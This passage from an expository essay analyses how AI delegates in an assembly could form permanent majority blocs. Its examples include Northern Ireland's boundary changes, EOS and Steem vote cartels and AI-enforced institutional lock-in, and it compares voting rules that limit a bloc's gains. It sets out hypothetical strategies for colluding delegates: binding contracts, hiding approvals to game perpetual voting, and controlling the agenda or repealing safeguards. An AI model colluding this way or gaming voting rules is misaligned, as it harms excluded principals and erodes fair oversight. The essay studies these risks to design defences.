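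Gelman's measure also gives a different best bloc size from Riker's. In a large assembly of $n$ voters, members gain the most power from a single bloc of about $1.4\sqrt{n}$, or about 14 in an assembly of 101. A member of a bloc of 13 or 15 would be decisive about 19% of the time, compared with 11% in a bloc of 51 and 8% with no blocs. A bloc of 51 always wins, but each member has little say over what it does. Delegates that want money for their principals should therefore prefer the bare majority, while those that want influence over decisions may do better in a small bloc.

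In this model, even an outsider with no power gets the result they want half the time, because opinions are random and the bloc often happens to agree with them. Outsiders become permanent losers only if the bloc's interests are consistently opposed to theirs, as they are when the assembly divides money.

Gelman conjectures that blocs will keep forming and breaking up, since some group can always gain by rearranging itself. This assumes that voters can leave whenever they like. Binding contracts would take away that freedom, including from the 25 members of a 51-member bloc whom the other 26 outvote.

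### Northern Ireland, 1921 to 1972

Northern Ireland's parliament shows how far a human majority can get with some of these methods. Unionists, who were mostly Protestant and wanted to stay in the United Kingdom, won 40 of the 52 seats in its first election, in May 1921. Most Catholics were nationalists who wanted a united Ireland. The Ulster Unionist Party formed every government until 1972, according to an essay published by Gale.

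Northern Ireland's first two parliamentary elections used proportional representation, which gives parties seats roughly in line with their votes. In the second, in 1925, the Unionists fell to 32 of the 52 seats. The government then divided most of the country into single-seat constituencies before the 1929 election. According to ARK, a Northern Irish research archive, the change was really aimed at Labour, the Liberals and independent unionists, because all three had gained seats in 1925. The Unionists never fell as low as 32 seats again. In nine general elections under the new system, between 19 and 33 of the 52 members had no opponent.

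The change was therefore mainly a defence against division among Protestant voters, though it might look like an attack on the nationalists. In the running example, the Unionists were more worried about losing C than about D and E.

In ARK's view, parliamentary boundaries were probably no more distorted than other single-seat constituencies, but the party's supporters had heavily manipulated the boundaries for local councils. The best-known case is Londonderry. The Cameron Commission, an official inquiry, reported in 1969 that the city had 14,429 Catholic voters and 8,781 others, yet Unionists held 12 of the 20 council seats. About 70% of the Catholic voters lived in a single ward that elected only eight councillors. Local elections also long excluded many adults who did not pay property rates.

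Unionist rule ended when the British government suspended the parliament in 1972 after years of growing violence, not through a vote inside the parliament. According to the UK Parliament, an act of July 1973 abolished the Northern Ireland parliament, and an executive shared by the two sides took office in January 1974.

A bloc of AI delegates could copy the Unionists' changes to the voting rules, but its members would probably be held together by something different. Unionists shared a religion and a firm opinion on one overriding question, so their majority resembles the kind that forms without any deal. Delegates who divide money have no such common cause and would have to rely on contracts. They may also have no higher authority above them, as the Unionists had in the British government, particularly in an online organisation whose members live in many countries.

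### Vote cartels on two blockchains

Blockchains that elect their operators are closer to AI delegates in that software counts the votes and carries out the results. On EOS, which launched in 2018, token holders elect 21 "block producers", who maintain the shared ledger and earn new tokens for it. Each holder can give the full weight of their tokens to each of up to 30 candidates, so a group with slightly more votes than everyone else combined can fill all 21 places. The rule also makes it easy to trade votes, because supporting an ally takes nothing away from one's own candidate.

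In September 2018 a leaked spreadsheet appeared to show vote trading on the EOS blockchain. It indicated that Huobi, a cryptocurrency exchange that ran its own block producer, was voting for 20 other candidates, 16 of which voted for Huobi in return. Huobi denied wrongdoing. Votes on EOS are public and voters can change them at any time, so trading partners can check on one another and withdraw support from anyone who breaks the deal, without needing a binding contract.

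The takeover of Steem, a blockchain for social media, was more dramatic. Steem's token holders elected 20 main operators, called witnesses, under a similar rule. In February 2020 the entrepreneur Justin Sun bought Steemit, the company behind the blockchain, which held about a fifth of the tokens. The witnesses feared that Sun would use its tokens to control elections, so they changed the software to freeze the tokens.

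On 2 March three exchanges, Binance, Huobi and Poloniex, cast votes with tokens their customers had deposited, and Sun's side replaced all 20 witnesses. Binance and Huobi later withdrew their votes. On 20 March Sun's opponents copied the ledger to a new blockchain called Hive and left out Steemit's tokens. In May the witnesses who now controlled Steem changed its software to seize about 23.6 million tokens from 64 accounts, including those of prominent opponents.

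Both sides used control of the software against voters they disliked. This is the clearest warning for assemblies of AI delegates, because whoever controls the voting system there might also control the voters. The exchanges' customers were like principals whose delegates vote without asking them. But votes on Steem depended on wealth, and one buyer with powerful allies took control, whereas A, B and C start with one vote each and have to find partners.

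The losers on Steem could also leave and take a copy of the ledger with them, but D and E cannot copy a town square or a common fund. They might be able to stop contributing to the fund, which would limit what the bloc could take from them.

### Whether a bloc could last for centuries

Institutions change when leaders die, successors change course or officials rebel. *AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2023) argues that artificial general intelligence (AGI), defined as AI that can do any task at least as well and as cheaply as a human, could remove these causes of change. An institution could store AI systems that understand its goals in detail, keep copies in many places, and use error correction to stop the data from decaying. AI systems loyal to those goals would replace human officials.

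The systems might still change as they learned, so for important decisions the institution could restart a copy in its original state and ask for its judgement. It could also consult many copies with slightly different experiences and take a majority vote, so that random changes cancelled out. Finnveden and colleagues conclude that an institution with uncontested economic and military power could probably last for millions of years. They are confident that it could store the information and suppress challengers, but less certain that AI systems would keep their original goals. They mainly consider whether this is feasible and say little about how likely anyone is to do it.

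This technology would help a bloc with promises too vague to turn into simple code. If A, B and C disagreed about which "important interests" they had promised to support, they could restart their arbitrator as it was on the day they signed, so members would not have to worry that its judgement had drifted.

Long-lived delegates probably matter less than loyal enforcement. Finnveden and colleagues cite an analysis by Anders Sandberg in which the average dictator would have held power only four years longer without ageing, so most dictators evidently lose power in other ways.

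Goldstein and Salib, writing in August 2026, object that no institution in history has had the dominance that this argument assumes. They think the main question is how such an institution could arise. Elections, separate branches of government and individual rights all exist partly to prevent it. Goldstein and Salib also doubt that groups who disagree would want an AI to enforce a deal so strictly and for so long, when contracts and legislation already offer commitments that vary in length and strength.

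Their doubt is more convincing for a world government, which would need broad support, than for a bare majority. Fifty-one delegates do not need the consent of the other 50, and they have reason to want a strict deal, because outsiders can break up a loose one. Goldstein and Salib also rely on the idea that losers accept election results because they expect to win later, an expectation that a permanent majority removes.

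But their point about dominance also applies to a small assembly. A bloc in a residents' association has no army, and however loyal its members are, it can last only as long as courts and legislators allow. Finnveden and colleagues suggest that institutions could become stable gradually, first securing themselves for a few decades and later for longer. A bloc that tried this would give outside authorities time to intervene, if they noticed and still had the power to do so. The same methods could preserve a fair procedure, such as a rule that every principal gets 12 units.

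### Always losing with an equal vote

D and E may have a complaint even though they have one vote each, like everyone else. In *The Constitution of Equality* (2008), the philosopher Thomas Christiano distinguishes the problem of a minority that always loses from tyranny. A majority may sincerely try to treat a minority well, but only by its own idea of good treatment. If the minority always loses, it lives in a world that other people have shaped entirely to their own views. Christiano bases democracy's authority on its treating people publicly as equals, and thinks this authority weakens when the same group loses every time.

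The legal scholar Lani Guinier argued in *The Tyranny of the Majority* (1994) that people should take turns. She describes a children's magazine that asked readers which game six children would play if four raised their hands for tag and two for hide-and-seek. Her young son answered that they would play both, first tag and then hide-and-seek. Guinier considers majority rule fair when majorities change, because today's winners then have to consider that they may lose tomorrow, a worry that a fixed majority does not have.

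Majoritarians reply that any protection for the minority must treat somebody unequally. The mathematician Kenneth May proved in 1952 that with two options, majority rule is the only method that always gives an answer, treats all voters alike and both options alike, and lets a single changed vote break a tie. If D and E could veto proposals, the rule would favour whatever happens when nothing passes. Majority rule also satisfies the most people. If the six children always play tag, four get their choice each time, while taking turns would satisfy three on average.

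That calculation counts satisfied children but does not account for whether they are the same ones every day, which is Guinier's complaint. It also does not justify a bloc that divides money, because the principals receive 60 units in total whether three of them share it or all five do.

The majoritarian reply is strongest when most people want the same thing. If three of the five principals prefer roads to schools, a rule that sometimes let the other two win would overrule three people to please two. But if C votes for roads only because of a deal, the majority of principals has lost. The majority also loses when 26 members of a bloc decide for an assembly of 101 and the other 75 principals disagree. In both cases, a majoritarian has as much reason to object as Christiano or Guinier.

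## Voting rules that limit what a bloc can take

An assembly can give D and E a share without breaking up the bloc by changing how votes turn into decisions. To compare the rules, suppose that A, B and C always vote together, coordinate perfectly and turn down every bribe. Under simple majority rule, their principals get 20 units each at every session, and the principals of D and E get nothing.

### Requiring more votes

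If every decision needs all five votes, D alone can defeat (20, 20, 20, 0, 0). How much this helps D depends on the fallback, which is what each principal receives when nothing passes. If the fallback is 12 units each, D never has to accept less than 12. In the running example it is zero, so D gains from accepting any positive offer. Suppose A, B and C install code that votes against every proposal except one giving 19 units to each of them and 1.5 each to D and E. D and E must then choose between 1.5 units and nothing. They could install code that rejects any share below 12, but if both sides install such code, no proposal passes and all five principals receive nothing.

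A rule that requires four votes limits the bloc even less. The bloc needs only one of the two outsiders, D and E, so it can offer a single unit to whichever accepts first and keep the other 59. D and E can prevent this only by promising each other to refuse, which would make them a bloc too.

Unanimity is more useful against decisions that leave someone worse off than before. D or E could veto the project that gives A, B and C 15 units each and leaves D and E 30 units worse off each. But if that project were already under way, A alone could veto ending it. Casella, Laslier and Macé (2017) argue in *Democracy for Polarized Committees* that when a fixed 60% opposes a fixed 40% on every issue, vetoes and supermajority rules stall every vote. Ali's language-model representatives mostly stalled in this way under unanimity.

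McGann (2004), in *The Tyranny of the Supermajority*, argues that simple majority rule protects the worst-off minority better than any other rule because it makes a bad outcome easiest to overturn. If two of five voters are suffering under an existing arrangement, they need one more vote to change it under majority rule, two more under a four-vote rule, and three more under unanimity.

The general argument for majority rule starts with someone who does not yet know which side they will be on and wants the worst outcome they could be stuck with to be as good as possible. They are stuck with an outcome if no winning coalition that includes them would replace it. Requiring more votes can add outcomes they would be stuck with but never removes any, so the worst one may get worse but cannot improve. Majority rule has the lowest threshold that cannot produce two contradictory decisions.

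A higher threshold can even create permanent losers. Suppose an assembly of eight has two groups of three and one group of two. If five votes are enough to win, any two groups can win together. If six are needed, the two larger groups can still win together, but the group of two can never help anyone win, so nobody has a reason to bargain with it. McGann also notes that opponents of civil rights in the US Senate used its supermajority rules to obstruct reform.

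McGann expects no single cohesive majority to dominate everyone else, and the argument relies on the losers being able to find new partners. Once A, B and C have committed to one another, no coalition that includes D can win under majority rule, and D can get zero forever. Under unanimity with a fallback of 12, D always gets at least 12. So a perfectly coordinated bloc reverses McGann's ranking of the two rules, as long as the fallback is fair.

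*Counter-Majoritarian Democracy* (2021) supports the same conclusion on grounds of equality. It argues that the majoritarian view of power overlooks the power of numbers, and so cannot explain why members of a persistent minority are unequal even though they have equal votes. It concludes that democratic equality sometimes requires unequal procedures, such as those of a federal system. *Guarding Against Minority Rule* (2026) accepts that democracy needs some counter-majoritarian protections for rights and for the democratic process, but objects to institutions that systematically let a partisan minority thwart the majority. A general veto both protects D and lets it thwart the majority, since D can use it to resist exploitation or to keep an unfair advantage.

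### Drawing one ballot

Under lottery voting, everyone casts a ballot and a random draw picks the one that decides. Amar (1984) proposed this for electing legislators. A candidate with 60% of the votes would have a 60% chance of winning. *Democracy, Political Equality, and Majority Rule* (Saunders 2010) uses the same procedure to show that a democracy can treat its members as equals without majority rule, since every ballot has the same chance of deciding.

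If the five delegates divide the 60 units by lottery, the delegate drawn can take everything. Each delegate has a one-in-five chance of getting 60 units, an average of 12. If A, B and C agree to share whenever one of them is drawn, they win 60% of the time and average 36 units together, or 12 each. D and E also average 12 each, so the bloc gains nothing on average by pooling its votes.

| Delegates who agree to share | Chance that one of them wins | Share of each when they win | Average for each |
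|---|---|---|---|
| One | 20% | 60 | 12 |
| Three | 60% | 20 | 12 |
| Four | 80% | 15 | 12 |
| Five | 100% | 12 | 12 |

Sharing makes each member's income more predictable, and the largest group makes it the most predictable. Delegates whose principals dislike risk would therefore want everyone to join, whereas under Riker's size principle they had a reason to stop at three. Even without sharing, luck largely evens out over time. After 100 sessions each principal would have 1,200 units on average, and usually between about 960 and 1,440.

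The lottery is less attractive when a decision can do harm. A delegate whose ballot is drawn could approve a project that gains its principal one unit and takes 30 from each of the others. A lottery also satisfies fewer principals on ordinary questions. If three principals want roads and two want schools, majority rule satisfies three every time, while a lottery satisfies 2.6 on average.

### Bargaining as if votes were chances

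A lottery that draws one ballot at random to decide the outcome can encourage delegates to compromise when they vote. Suppose the bloc wants to use the town square for a market, and D and E want a park. Each side values its own plan at 10 and the other side's at zero, and everyone values a plan with room for both at 7. Under majority rule, the bloc chooses the market. Under a lottery, if each side insists on its own plan, the bloc's members have a 60% chance of getting 10, for an expected value of 6, while D and E have an expected value of 4. All five do better by voting for the shared plan, which gives them 7.

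Bostrom's *Moral uncertainty* (2009) uses this effect in a proposal for people who are unsure which moral theory is correct. They imagine a parliament to which each theory sends delegates in proportion to how probable they think it is. The delegates bargain and vote as if each option's chance of winning equalled its share of the votes, but the parliament takes whichever option gets the most votes. Bostrom wanted to remove the 50% threshold that "gives a majority bloc absolute power" without leaving decisions to chance.

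Newberry and Ord (2021), in *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, call the version with a real draw "proportional chances voting". They acknowledge that, in practice, it would sometimes select an option with very little support. The pretended draw avoids this, and in an imaginary parliament one can stipulate that the delegates do not know the draw is pretended. But Newberry and Ord note that members of a real parliament would see through it, at least over time.

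AI delegates would soon notice that the option with the most votes always wins, and A, B and C would go back to voting for the market. So the assembly has to actually draw a ballot and follow it. If bargaining succeeds, the draw does not affect the outcome, because all five ballots name the shared plan. If bargaining fails, the assembly must accept whichever option is on the drawn ballot.

### Saving votes for a few issues

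The economist Alessandra Casella's storable votes let a minority win some of the time without using a lottery. Every voter gets the same number of votes and can spread them over several issues or concentrate them on a few. In the version Casella and colleagues studied, each voter has as many votes as there are issues, everyone votes on all the issues at once, and a coin toss decides ties.

The bloc of A, B and C has nine votes to divide among three issues, and D and E have six. If the bloc puts three votes on each issue, D and E can put all six on one and win it. To be sure of winning all three, the bloc would need seven votes on each, or 21 in total. But if it knows which issue D and E have chosen, it can put seven votes there and one on each of the others, and win all three. Each side therefore has to keep the other from predicting where it will put its votes.

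The bloc's best strategy is to put one, three and five votes on the three issues in random order. D and E then always win an issue if they put six votes on it, win two times out of three with four votes, and win one time out of three with two. Each of their votes is therefore worth a sixth of a victory, so their six votes win one issue on average however they divide them. They can guarantee this average against any plan the bloc chooses by choosing at random, with equal probability, between putting all six votes on one issue and putting four on one and two on another.

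If the three issues were how to divide the 60 units in each of three sessions, the bloc would win two on average, and D and E would win one. Each bloc member would then receive 40 units over the three sessions, or 13.3 per session, and D and E would each receive 30, or 10 per session. Under majority rule, each bloc member would receive 20 units per session, and D and E would receive none.

Casella and colleagues tested the rule on 135 Columbia University students. Two opposed groups decided four issues, and each student had four votes. The group sizes were one against two, two against three, or two against four. Students played ten rounds without communication, then ten in which each side could first chat privately for two minutes.

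The minorities won close to the share that theory predicted for two perfectly coordinated groups. Minorities half the size of the majority won about 25% of the issues, and minorities of two facing majorities of three won 33%. Letting both sides coordinate made very little difference. The students often departed from the exact strategies in the theory, but nearly all minority members understood that they should concentrate their votes on one or two issues. In one round, the majority spread its votes evenly because a member thought the minority was "not smart enough to do 2 urns 4 balls". The minority did that, putting four votes on each of two issues, and won both.

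Casella and colleagues also calculated how well the majorities could have done with a perfect response to the minorities' voting pattern. Minority pairs who could chat would still have won 28% of the issues against majorities of three. The minority's success therefore did not depend mainly on the majority's mistakes, which is good evidence that the rule can withstand a well-coordinated bloc.

The bloc would do much better if it could predict each individual choice. If D and E run on the same model as A, for example, A might guess which issue they will favour even when they try to choose at random. D and E should therefore use a random number generator, agree on their plan in private, and keep their votes secret until everyone has voted.

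The bloc could also exploit the choice of issues. Casella and colleagues assume that all issues are equally important. If one proposal divides 60 units and the other two concern the colour of a bench and the name of a path, the bloc can cast seven votes on the first proposal and win it every time. It could do the same by combining several divisions into one proposal. Storable votes therefore require someone outside the bloc to control how the assembly groups its decisions.

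The rule also becomes weaker as the minority shrinks. If the majority has more votes per issue than the minority has in total, it can win everything by spreading its votes evenly. With three issues, this happens when the majority is more than three times the size of the minority. A bare majority of 51 out of 101 is far below that limit, and the other 50 could expect to win almost half of a long list of equally important issues.

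### Paying the square of the votes

Under quadratic voting, voters buy votes on each issue, and the price is the square of the number they buy. One vote costs 1 unit, two cost 4 and three cost 9. The price of each extra vote rises steadily, so someone who cares twice as much about an issue will buy about twice as many votes. The money goes back to the voters in equal shares. The economist Glen Weyl, who developed the rule, wanted decisions to reflect how much people care as well as how many people are on each side.

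Voters who work together can buy votes more cheaply. One voter who wants 12 votes has to pay 144 units. Three voters can buy four each for 16, or 48 in total, a third of the price. In general, if $k$ voters split a purchase of $V$ votes equally, they pay

$$k\left(\frac{V}{k}\right)^2 = \frac{V^2}{k}.$$

Coordination also gives members a reason to buy more votes. An extra vote bought by A also helps B and C, so each member of a coordinated bloc buys votes as if its own stake were the total stake of all three. The table is based on the assumption that delegates buy votes in proportion to their stakes, and it covers two choices. The first is whether to adopt (20, 20, 20, 0, 0) instead of equal shares, in which case the bloc's members would gain 8 units each and D and E would lose 12 each. The second is whether to adopt the harmful project.

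| Who coordinates | Votes for and against the unequal division | Votes for and against the harmful project |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 24 to 24 | 45 to 60 |
| A, B and C | 72 to 24 | 135 to 60 |
| Both sides | 72 to 48 | 135 to 120 |

Without coordination, the harmful project fails because D and E would lose more than the others would gain. When both sides coordinate, it passes because the bloc has three members to buy votes and its opponents have only two. D and E could stop it only if they stood to lose more than 67.5 units between them. Quadratic voting still protects them somewhat better than majority rule, under which they would be outvoted however much they stood to lose.

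In *The Robustness of Quadratic Voting* (2017), Weyl argued that one of two things deters collusion unless it happens on a very large scale. Members of a colluding group have a reason to buy fewer votes than they promised, because each pays for their own votes while all of them share the benefit. If they keep their promises, outsiders who expect collusion will buy more votes to counter it.

Neither reply is reassuring about a permanent majority of AI delegates. If automatic contracts make each member buy the agreed number of votes, no member can secretly save money by buying fewer. Outsiders can respond by buying more votes, but the table shows the bloc winning even against two perfectly coordinated opponents. Weyl's conclusion also makes an exception for collusion on a very large scale, and a bloc containing most of the voters is collusion on that scale.

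Another response is to discount the votes of people who are likely to act together. In *Beyond Collusion Resistance* (2022), Joel Miller, Weyl and Leon Erichsen proposed doing this with information about people's social ties. However, it is hard to distinguish a bloc from people who share an opinion. Three principals who independently want a road might lose influence because their delegates often vote alike. Delegates that planned to collude could also try to hide their connections.

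### Remembering who lost

Perpetual voting, which the computer scientist Martin Lackner introduced in 2020, gives more weight to voters who have lost before. One version, Perpetual Consensus, works as follows for five delegates.

1. Each delegate starts with a weight of 1 and approves any options it likes.
2. The option whose supporters have the largest total weight wins. A delegate whose weight has fallen to zero or below doesn't count.
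3. Each delegate then gains 1, and the supporters who counted towards the winning option share a charge of 5.

Suppose A, B and C approve one option at every session, and D and E approve another. The table shows each side's total weight before each vote.

| Session | A, B and C | D and E | Winners |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 2 | A, B and C |
| 2 | 1 | 4 | D and E |
| 3 | 4 | 1 | A, B and C |
| 4 | 2 | 3 | D and E |
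| 5 | 5 | 0 | A, B and C |

After the fifth session, both sides are back at their starting weights. The bloc has won three of the five votes and D and E have won two, in proportion to their numbers. If the winners split all 60 units each time, each bloc member receives 20 units three times, and D and E each receive 30 twice. Every delegate averages 12 units per session, even though the bloc always votes together.

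The bloc can win more disputed votes by hiding what it wants. Suppose that before the first session in the table, all five principals want new street lights. If every delegate approves them, each gains 1 and loses 1, so the weights do not change. But if A, B and C approve nothing, the lights still pass with the support of D and E, and the whole charge is deducted from D and E's weights. The bloc's total weight rises to 6, while D and E's total falls to −1. The bloc then wins three of the next four disputed votes instead of two. D and E could also hide their support for the lights, but then all five might go without them.

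The rule also treats every decision as equally important. A bloc that controlled the agenda could put worthless questions to the vote at sessions 2 and 4 and divide the money only at sessions 1, 3 and 5. D and E would win two votes out of five and receive no money. They could save their weight by approving nothing on the worthless questions, so both sides would have to look for unimportant votes to lose.

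Shah, Abels and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Delegates Resolve Fairness Issues in Perpetual Voting with Partial Turnout*, studied how absence affects these rules. Under Perpetual Consensus, an absent voter gains weight at every vote and never loses any for supporting a winning option, so someone who often stays away returns with too much influence. They proposed giving each absent voter an artificial delegate that predicts which options the voter would approve.

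The delegates were simple statistical models that estimated from each voter's earlier choices how much the voter cared about features such as cost and feasibility. Shah and colleagues tested them in simulations of 20 voters, 14 in a majority group and six in a minority. The voters chose among five options at each of 50 votes, and the researchers averaged the results over 100 simulations.

When absent voters had no delegates, influence became more unequal under Perpetual Consensus, and the longest runs of votes in which a voter got nothing they approved of grew longer. Delegates kept both measures close to their full-turnout values until voters missed more than half of the votes, which left the models too little to learn from. Members of small minorities still had to wait longer for a win. The rules worked well when opinions within each group were very similar, because they could then alternate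 between the two groups.

The simulation also included a rule that always picks the option with the most approvals and ignores past losses. Under this rule the minority sometimes did better when people were absent, and Shah and colleagues think this happened when many majority members stayed away at once. Delegates that restore full turnout would remove those chances. So in an assembly that keeps ordinary majority voting, reliable AI delegates could make a majority more permanent even if they never bargain.

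The simulated delegates only predicted honest approvals, so they could not test whether a bloc would cheat. They do suggest a partial safeguard, which is to have an independent model vote for every absent member. A, B and C could then no longer build up weight by skipping votes on things they wanted. The three could still attend and approve nothing, unless the assembly let the model overrule them.

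### Removing the prize

The rules described so far change who wins, but in *Politics by Principle, Not Interest* (1998), James Buchanan and Roger Congleton proposed limiting what winners can do. They argued that political measures should satisfy a principle of generality, meaning that they treat everyone alike, as laws are supposed to. Under this principle, a government could tax all incomes at the same rate and pay everyone the same grant, but a majority could not tax its opponents to pay itself.

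This rule allows the five delegates only equal divisions. A, B and C can get at most 12 units each, and only by giving D and E the same. They therefore have no reason to form a bloc to divide the money, however well they coordinate. The rule also requires no lottery, record of past votes or information about how much anyone cares.

The bloc would look for measures that apply equally on paper but favor its own principals in practice. If A, B and C's principals live north of the river, their delegates could vote to repair every street on that side. The measure covers everyone who lives there, but three principals benefit while all five pay. Someone has to decide whether such a measure treats people alike, and a delegate that can search thousands of possible descriptions will find many that sound neutral. Equal treatment is much easier to enforce for cash payments than for roads, libraries or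 planning permission.

Equal treatment also rules out some good decisions. The assembly could not give extra help to a principal whose house had flooded. It could not use the common fund to compensate D and E for the harm a valuable project would do them, because the money would go to some people and not to others.

The principle does little about majorities that rest on shared opinions. If three of five principals always want bars to close early, a law that closes all bars early treats everyone by the same rule, and the other two still lose. Lotteries, storable votes and perpetual voting would let them win sometimes.

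### Who can change the rule

These protections are worth little if the bloc can repeal them by an ordinary vote. Under lottery voting, the deciding ballot at each session has a 60% chance of coming from the bloc. If that ballot can also abolish the lottery, the bloc has a 99% chance of being able to abolish it within five sessions. With storable votes over three issues, the bloc can put seven of its nine votes on a proposal to return to majority rule. It might lose the other two issues, but once majority rule returned, it could win every later vote. Under Perpetual Consensus, the bloc could change the rule at the first session, before its weight falls.

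The assembly therefore has to make its voting rule harder to change than its other decisions, as a bloc would to protect its gains, or leave changes to an outside authority. But if a change requires all five votes, the bloc can also prevent fixes to the rule. If the assembly adopts perpetual voting and D later discovers that the bloc has been hiding its support for things everyone wants, any of the bloc's three members could veto a correction.

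An expiry date would force the delegates to reconsider the rule, but the result would depend on what happens if they cannot agree on a new one. If the assembly goes back to simple majority rule, A, B and C can wait for the rule to expire and then outvote the other delegates.
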